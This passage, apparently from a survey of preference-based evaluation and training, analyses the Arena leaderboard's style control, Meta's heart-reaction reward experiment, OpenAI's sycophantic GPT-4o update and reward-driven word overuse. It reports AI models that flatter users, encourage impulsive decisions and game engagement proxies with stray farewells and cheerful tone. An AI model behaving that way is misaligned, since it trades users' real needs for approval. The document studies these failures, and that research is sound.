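Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the very negative answers were often replies to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh tone. A regression that treats tone as separate from substance will misdescribe votes on such requests.

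### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over style on the site arose the same month, when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. It appeared in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison at first thought this was the model Meta had released, then noticed that Meta had credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement.

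LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

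With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, and the control had worked perfectly, the experimental version should have fallen much further. The control covered only length and formatting, not the cheerful tone, and Chen and colleagues list the experimental version among the models that dropped when they also controlled for sentiment.

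The experimental version may also have given better answers, or technical problems may have held back the released one. Meta's head of generative AI blamed reports of uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their set-ups. The Decoder adds that models' scores often differ only marginally, so 32nd place may sound worse than it was.

Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena will remove a model whose public release differs from the version it tested until it can evaluate the model again. Developers may still test several variants privately before a release. Picking the variant with the best score favours variants that scored well by luck, but Arena marks scores from such tests as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release.

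### Style control on the site today

Style control is now a routine part of Arena's rankings. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings, includes it. Arena's *FAQ* lists style control as a reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, because the model makes extra features easy to add.

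Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search ranking switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, by default because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This suggests that style control was the default for chat. The difference in how style affected votes also means that the coefficients from chat don't measure a general human preference for long answers.

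Arena has used the same technique against biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026 it has turned some ordinary conversations on the site into battles between two models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

In July 2026 the company also began ranking models with reward models built on its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Those rankings may reflect both the voters' stylistic preferences and others that come from the reward models themselves.

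### When better answers are longer

The regression has terms for length and formatting but none for correctness or completeness. In the made-up case with models A and B, suppose each model writes longer answers on subjects it has learned well. Voters would then choose the longer answer because it is better informed, but the regression would attribute its success to length. If A had learned more subjects well, its adjusted score would understate that advantage.

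LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example that step-by-step answers to reasoning questions tend to be both longer and better. It calls the worked reasoning an unobserved confounder. But if voters want to see the working, length is also a mediator, and holding it fixed removes a real benefit. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could measure their effects more directly.

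Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to separate style from substance. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with another, unnamed model. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI controls for length and Markdown, and for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to arrive.

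Scale AI suggests that users may associate a long wait with careful thought. Some models do take longer because they write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and the versions of Claude that do this beat the versions that don't on difficult prompts. If the reasoning makes an answer both slower and better, adjusting for the delay removes some of the credit for the better answer. When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh, while the version without it fell from second to fourth.

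OpenAI's o3 often returned its answers to Scale AI without Markdown, and it rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI controlled for Markdown. The control was probably useful because the missing formatting seems to have resulted from how the model was connected to the application, not from its knowledge.

### How the vote would fall at equal length

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) state the question behind these controls more explicitly: what would a model's win rate be if its answers were as long as its opponent's? AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline against which each model's answers are compared.

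The researchers fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\log\frac{P(m \succ b)}{1-P(m \succ b)} = \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x$$

Here *m* is the model under test, *b* is the baseline, ℓ is an answer's length and σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. This regression estimates a separate length effect φ for each model, unlike Arena's.

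The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. It is a prediction about answers the model never wrote. It assumes that only their length would change, but a real answer at half the length might have to leave out the explanation.

Dubois and colleagues tested length control by asking several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. With length control, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. This removed most of the benefit of asking for detail, but concise answers still scored lower, possibly because they left out something useful.

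Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena votes used in the comparison predated style control and also favoured long answers, so a score unaffected by length should not match them perfectly. The closer match suggests that the LLM judge favoured length more than Arena's voters did, and that the adjustment removed some of the excess.

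A length control can also raise the score of a model that gives bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers were useless, and the raw win rate was correctly low, at 3.7%. But the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

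### Whose preferences the ranking averages

A single coefficient for length also hides differences between voters. A value of 0.25 could mean that everyone slightly prefers longer answers, or that half the voters have a preference about twice as strong and the other half have none. If preferences vary, the ranking depends on who votes and what they ask. For example, someone fixing a program may want a much shorter answer than someone planning a holiday.

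Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how much voters differ. They used an early public set of Chatbot Arena votes from 13,383 users and ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo, the chess system that updates scores after every game. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

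The users differed in what they asked about and how they wrote, but much of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. The data covered 20 models, so a user with 25 votes saw each one only two or three times on average. Rankings from so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had identical tastes. The gap between the two methods also suggests noise, since both used the same votes. If a model has only two battles and wins or loses both, Bradley-Terry can give it an extreme strength, while Elo moves its score only a little from the starting value.

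Scale AI's users are a particular group too. Their median age is 31, and more than half have an advanced or professional degree. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, so estimating their individual tastes would be even harder. Their votes can show what they prefer on average for the prompts they write, which are mostly conversational.

### Whether style should count

Controlling for style assumes that the ranking is better without style's influence. Lambert argues that style is more than a distraction, because it is part of how people take in information. If two answers contain the same facts but one lets the reader find the relevant step in seconds, a voter who prefers that answer has noticed a real advantage. Its developer gets no credit for that advantage in the style-controlled ranking. LMSYS also accepts that people reasonably care about how a model's answers are presented.

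There are also good reasons to control for style. On AlpacaEval, a single instruction to give more detail can raise a model's win rate from 50% to 64%, and Dubois and colleagues argue that a test of models shouldn't depend so heavily on the prompt. Voters also notice a list or a cheerful opening immediately, while a factual error may take minutes to find. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters missed more errors when the answers sounded assertive. A polished style can therefore hide weaker content, which may be why the small models did so well in the 2024 ranking that didn't control for style. The votes aren't enough to confirm this, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

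Which ranking is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who will read a chatbot's ordinary answers every day has reason to look at the ranking without style control. A programmer who will specify the length and format of every answer should probably look at the ranking with style control. Anyone who needs accurate answers also needs a separate test of accuracy.

### Finished models and the question of training

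Arena's votes compare finished models, so they can't by themselves show how preference training changed any of them. A model's long, cheerful answers may come from reinforcement learning, from the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, or from neither. Arena's policy lets developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation, and this prompt alone could change the model's style.

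The experimental version of Maverick comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because Meta also released a standard version under the same name. LMArena said that Meta optimised the experimental version for human preference, but did not say how. Meta could have trained it on votes, written a different system prompt or selected the most popular of several variants, and each could have produced the same leaderboard result. To measure the effect of training, Arena's visitors would have to vote on checkpoints from a single training run, all with the same system prompt.

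## Heart reactions and thumbs-up: training on feedback from users of Meta AI and ChatGPT

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test of three versions of one chatbot on Meta AI, Meta's public assistant. Meta varied only how strongly the training rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji, then randomly assigned users to the three versions. Versions trained with a stronger reward for hearts received more of them, and their messages contained the word "bye" more often.

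### How a heart becomes a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted which new users stayed. If a user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot that day. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

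This is weak support for treating hearts as a goal. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. The live test raised that rate by at most 0.028 points, which by the same regression would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The true effect could be larger if each heart represents many satisfied people who didn't click, or zero if people who give hearts often are more likely to return anyway.

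To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, to predict which had received one. Its input included up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), but they were poor at separating factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected the reward to improve only tone or style.

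The researchers also checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts. The average score it gave each version's responses to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when that version was tested live.

### Three weights in a live test

All three new versions started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The training combined a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7), a safety reward (weight 0.3) and the predicted-heart reward (weight 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

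| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Messages ending in a follow-up question | | about half as many | about half as many |
| Average length | | +1% | −2% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (−4%) | 1.28 (−16%) |
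| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

This is a dose-response design, in which different groups get different amounts of a treatment and researchers check whether the outcome changes with the amount. Hearts rose by 9.7 points for the first 0.1 of weight and by about 9 points for each further 0.1. A difference between two versions could be an accident of one training run. A steady rise across three versions makes that less likely, though the team trained only one version at each weight.

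The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the middle version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the strongest. They are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every message as independent even though they had randomised users, not messages, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. If the true standard error were 9% larger, the middle version's interval would include zero. The strongest version's interval would still exclude zero if the standard error were almost three times as large.

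The fall of 0.25 points is easier to interpret than the percentages for helpfulness, which mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fall means annotators would prefer an answer from the weight-0 version about 56% of the time.

Raising the heart weight to 0.3 cut the helpfulness reward's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, and Han and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to this dilution. They found that the heart and helpfulness rewards were generally positively correlated, so the fall doesn't show that answers which earn hearts are unhelpful. Predicted hearts tended to conflict with safety, however, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a proper one.

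With the heart reward, the predicted-heart score rose by 18% and 33%, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the confidence intervals, so the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after training had optimized against it, but hearts were a flawed measure of what users need.

### How many hearts "bye" could have earned

Han and colleagues noticed the problem because of misplaced farewells. The strongest version said goodbye each time one user repeated some gibberish. In another sample, the reward model gave a high score to a reply that answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". The researchers traced the goodbyes to the reward model's training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction.

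That figure allows a rough estimate of what the word contributed. Per million messages, the strongest version used "bye" in 28,000, compared with 7,200 for the version with no heart reward, so it wrote 20,800 extra farewells. Suppose that the word itself causes the doubling, so that adding "bye" to a message raises its chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%. The extra farewells would then have earned

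$$20{,}800 \times (0.002 - 0.001) \approx 21 \text{ hearts}$$

The strongest version gained 280 hearts per million messages. If the extra messages containing "bye" received hearts at the average rate, they would explain about 2 of the 28 percentage points of that gain. For the middle version, they would explain 13 of the 97 extra hearts per million messages, or 1.3 of the 9.7 points. To explain the strongest version's whole gain, the extra farewells would have needed hearts at more than 14 times the average rate.

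Across the three versions, the share of messages containing "bye" correlates at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions, but the word accounts for little of the gain in hearts. Its use does show that the reward is faulty, since a user who has just said hello doesn't need a goodbye.

The changes from one weight to the next suggest the same conclusion. Going from 0 to 0.1 added 1.3 points to the share of messages with "bye" and 9.7% to hearts. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 added only 0.8 points to the share with "bye" but another 18 to hearts. Follow-up questions had already halved at 0.1 and fell no further at 0.3. Neither marker closely follows the rise in hearts, but this is only suggestive because the interval around the middle version is so wide.

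The published count also leaves out farewells that don't use the word "bye", such as "take care" and "have a wonderful day". If farewells of every kind had risen by 10 percentage points and each doubled the chance of a heart, they would explain 10 of the 28 points.

Tone may explain more of the extra engagement than either. The heart-trained versions scored as more cheerful on an automatic sentiment classifier and used more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues suspect that this shift drove the extra engagement. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone would plausibly matter most. But none of the three versions changed tone alone, so the test can't measure how much tone contributed.

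In those conversations, it is also harder to treat warmth as only a matter of style. When a user said they were having a bad day, the weight-0 reply ended by asking what was on their mind. A reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Some people would find the second reply kinder, while others would prefer to be asked. Heart reactions show that users liked a reply, but not whether it helped them.

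### Farewells produce both the word and the heart

The estimate of 2 points may overstate the effect of "bye", because it assumes that the word caused the extra hearts in the training data, when it may have caused none of them. The end of a conversation is a confounder, since people who have enjoyed the conversation tend to leave a heart as they go, and a chatbot naturally replies with a goodbye when its user says goodnight.

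Suppose one message in ten is sent during a friendly farewell. Those messages get hearts 0.28% of the time and all others 0.08% of the time, whatever words they contain. The overall rate is then 0.1%. If 60% of the messages containing "bye" are sent during farewells, their heart rate is 0.6 × 0.28% + 0.4 × 0.08% = 0.2%, twice the average. But adding "bye" to a message in the middle of a conversation would not make a heart more likely.

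A reward model that sees the conversation could learn this, but the data make it hard. Ordinary preference data contain two answers to the same prompt, so the situation is the same for both. Each message with or without a heart comes from a different conversation, so the reward model has to separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the situation. It may score well at telling hearted messages from others partly because it recognises the situation.

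Han and colleagues tested whether unpaired data is good enough to train a reward model. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on this data was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs. But choosing at random made good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt, so the label could not be predicted from the prompt. In Meta AI's traffic, the prompt can help predict the label, and the experiment did not test how well unpaired training works with that confounder.

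*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta report on developing role-playing chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes the same problem with thumbs-up. The team found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to score flattery highly.

They also found that users often give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. The question gets no credit, even though it may have made the answer possible, so the reward model learns to score wordy answers above clarifying questions. This could explain why follow-up questions halved in Han and colleagues' test. The mix of positive and negative reactions also differed between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so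 a reward model could predict reactions well from the kind of request alone.

Some of the repeated goodbyes may have come from the chatbot copying a "bye" from earlier in the conversation, even without a reward for doing so. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They conclude that models copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. The reward could still have contributed to the rise, though, if it favoured cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis.

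### The people who don't react

The 99.9% of messages without a heart include answers that users disliked, answers they liked well enough, and answers to people who never leave hearts. The reward model treats them all alike. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people with those interests have a large influence on the reward, which shapes replies to everyone else.

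Feedback is scarce in other products too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a programming assistant, found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations.

People who react may also have unusual opinions of the answer. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises this concern about BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot whose users flagged only 1.15% of messages as off-topic. If people click only when a message is exceptionally good or bad, the chatbot may be worse than its feedback suggests. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this kind of selection and found that a simple average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. They built the bias into the simulation, so the figures show how large the error could be but don't measure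 it in any real product.

### What randomising the versions settles

Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, the three groups should have contained similar shares of enthusiasts, companionship seekers and people who never click. Differences between users can't easily explain the 28% rise, so something about the strongest version caused it.

Randomising whole versions doesn't show which feature made the difference, because the versions differed in tone, farewells, missing questions and perhaps other features that nobody counted. Isolating the effect of "bye" would require assigning the word at random, for instance by deleting it from a random half of the strongest version's replies.

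Random assignment also balances only the start of each conversation. Users' later messages depend on the chatbot's replies, which matters because the published rate is hearts per message. Suppose conversations average ten messages and one conversation in a hundred receives a heart, a rate of 0.1%. If early goodbyes cut the average to eight messages and one conversation in a hundred still receives a heart, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Counting hearts per user would avoid the problem.

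The test also doesn't show whether users were better off. Han and colleagues warn that the farewells may improve short-term reactions but reduce long-term engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

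OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Something similar happened to helpfulness in Meta's test. ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow in that situation. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suspected the same cause after the rollback.

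The evidence that thumbs-up data caused the problem is much weaker than Meta's evidence about hearts. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up reward and no figures for different weights on that reward.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The trial may well have measured users' preferences correctly, but OpenAI was wrong to treat those preferences as sufficient reason for release.

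Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users willing to give direct feedback. In its first account of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term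 usefulness. It also said it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

Tracking return visits might not have revealed the April problem. Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times that users in the trial preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted in Khaleej Times). A count of visits can't show whether people return because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters them.

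Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team judged models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose among finished answers when building training data. They did so partly because their twelfth version failed on release. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test. Emoji use had also spiked. The team now treats a win rate above 65% from its own reward models as a warning sign.

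Another approach is to predict many behaviours instead of one reaction. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 signals, including whether users will gain an insight, complain, write at length or return within days. The developers can then choose which signals to reward and which to penalise.

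In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone made users agree 7.3 percentage points more often and shortened their messages by almost three words. Signs of distress also became rarer, but Zhu and colleagues think this was only because users were disclosing less. Rewarding a combination of 26 signals raised predicted retention without this drop in signs of distress, and a model trained on the combination improved retention in a live test.

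Even with the combined reward, the results depended on how the researchers used it. When they trained a model directly on it with reinforcement learning, the model's replies grew from 116 to 253 words, and the added text contributed little.

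## Overused words: tracing them to raters and to a reward signal

An overused word is easier to trace than a warm tone, because a program can find every use of it in a model's answers and training data. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether raters prefer texts with the words that chatbots overuse. In 2026, after its models began to mention goblins, OpenAI searched its training rewards for one that favoured the word.

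### From a word list to a choice between two abstracts

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became common in scientific papers once chatbots were in wide use. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) notes that Juzek and Ward's earlier studies of this change were consistent with RLHF playing a role but did not identify it as the source.

To build a list of suspect words for the new study, they compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. The Base version had been trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also been fine-tuned on instructions and trained on preferences. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used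 all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the original second halves.

The largest percentages are unreliable because 0.6 uses per million in a collection of about 2.3 million words is roughly one use. "Radar" was also in the top twenty, apparently because several of the abstracts were about radar.

Comparing Base with Instruct doesn't isolate preference training either. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing else in Instruct's training is known to cause overuse, but later evidence points to supervised fine-tuning as well. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in checkpoints from five families of open models. It became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five families, and rose again after DPO in the two that had released a DPO checkpoint.

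To find out whether people like the suspect words, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and dropped any that contained one of 21 notorious words, such as "realm". They then gave each text a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left(\text{percentage rise of word } w \text{ from Base to Instruct}\right)$$

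For each topic, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring one, and they used the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The two texts in each pair were nearly the same length.

The researchers recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded almost half for inattention, haste or incomplete answers, which left 4,039 choices. Given two texts, participants chose the one with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

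### How firm the preference is

A test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent gives a p-value below 0.01, but the choices came from about 210 people who all judged texts from the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests the estimate of 52.4% against zero rather than against 50%, which would mean no preference. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. That interval includes 50%, so a different set of abstracts might have shown no preference.

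The result for "nuanced" fits the theory less well. Raters preferred the high-scoring text only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These figures imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained it. "Nuanced" had risen more than any other word between Base and Instruct, and a single use adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total of 7.2 for high-scoring texts. If the words that rose most were the ones raters liked best, these pairs should have shown the strongest preference for the high-scoring text.

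Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out and put participants off, as "delve" does. If so, people who judged Llama's answers earlier may have liked a word that has since become a cliché. The researchers had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

The two texts in a pair were also separate compositions, so they could differ in sentence structure or clarity. Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and found no clear pattern. They think raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Another theory is that the words are more common in the raters' own dialects of English, but follow-up work has not supported it. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. An English dialect could explain this only if the overuse carries over from English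 into other languages.

### From a small preference to heavy use

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.096 points. Suppose a model can write two kinds of text that differ only in this respect. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the share *p* of the favoured kind follows

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times e^{0.096/\beta}$$

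where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 50% | Share after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% | 55% |

When the penalty is weak, training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training maximises the reward without any penalty, the model will always give that answer, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

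Juzek and Ward, however, did not train a model and had no access to the preference data behind Llama, so their study doesn't show that this amplification took place. The formula also assumes that nothing else about the texts affects the reward. For the pairs with "nuanced", it predicts that texts containing the word would become rarer, but Llama Instruct used the word more than 80 times as often as Base.

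There is direct evidence of amplification for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that were identical except for bold text, the model scored the bold one higher 57.5% of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which the bold answer always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 88%. Policies trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than the model they started from. The experiment used a few pairs that all favored bold, which is different from a slight preference across thousands of choices.

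Peng and colleagues could examine the preference data itself for "not X, but Y". The phrase appeared in 14.7% more of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones in the public data for Tülu 3, and in 26.5% more in the data for OLMo 2. But ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it less than the human writers in the study, while the five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as those writers. A preference in the data evidently doesn't always lead to overuse, and Peng and colleagues point out that their evidence about training is observational.

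Overuse can also occur without any known preference. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why models keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Only 3.8% of the stories in OLMo 3's later training contained any of the 11 unusual words that mark these stories, but that small share disproportionately influenced what the model wrote. Raters may also reinforce stock phrases by favouring familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that annotators tend to prefer answers that are already likely under the base model, even among equally correct answers. This tendency can hardly explain the overuse of "nuanced", though, because the base model almost never used the word.

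### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an overused word in ChatGPT's output back to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

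OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time, and a rise in one hand-picked word is weak evidence of a change in the model. Among thousands of words, some will become more common by chance, and people are more likely to ask about those. Users' requests may also have changed. If a fantasy game became popular in the same month, mentions of goblins would increase even if the model stayed the same.

The mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who avoids self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Mentions per response were therefore

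$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

times as common with Nerdy as without it.

This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the personality, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about games and folklore. It also doesn't show the effect of training, because a prompt with instructions to use playful language can be enough to make a model mention goblins.

A gap this large also makes the overall count sensitive to which settings people use. If both rates stayed the same and Nerdy's share of responses doubled to 5%, mentions across ChatGPT would rise by 66%. A share of about 9% would produce a 175% rise without any change in the model. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking as a result. At the rates above, moving all of Nerdy's users to other settings would cut mentions by about two-thirds, even though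 GPT-5.4 itself would be unchanged.

### The same task with and without a goblin

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs its models had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

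Comparing outputs for the same task prevents changes in users and prompts from skewing the result. A request for a fantasy story can't make the goblin outputs look better, because the outputs without goblins answered the same request. This comparison also best predicts what reinforcement learning will make more common.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined or how large the differences in reward were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would favour the creatures only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the figure counts small and large differences equally, so it can't show how much of the rise in goblins this reward explains.

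The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the word or the writing around it. OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness, and an answer that compares a software bug to a goblin is probably more playful throughout. The reward may therefore have scored each answer as intended, and "goblin" may have become common because it tends to appear in playful answers. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the creatures with plainer words and scoring the same answers again.

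Peng and colleagues tested "not X, but Y" in this way, reordering the sentence to "Y, not X" and scoring both versions with five public reward models. Where the context did not call for the contrast, three of the five scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth favored the original more weakly, and the fifth favored the reordered version, so a phrase's effect on the score can depend on the reward model.

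### How the goblins got out

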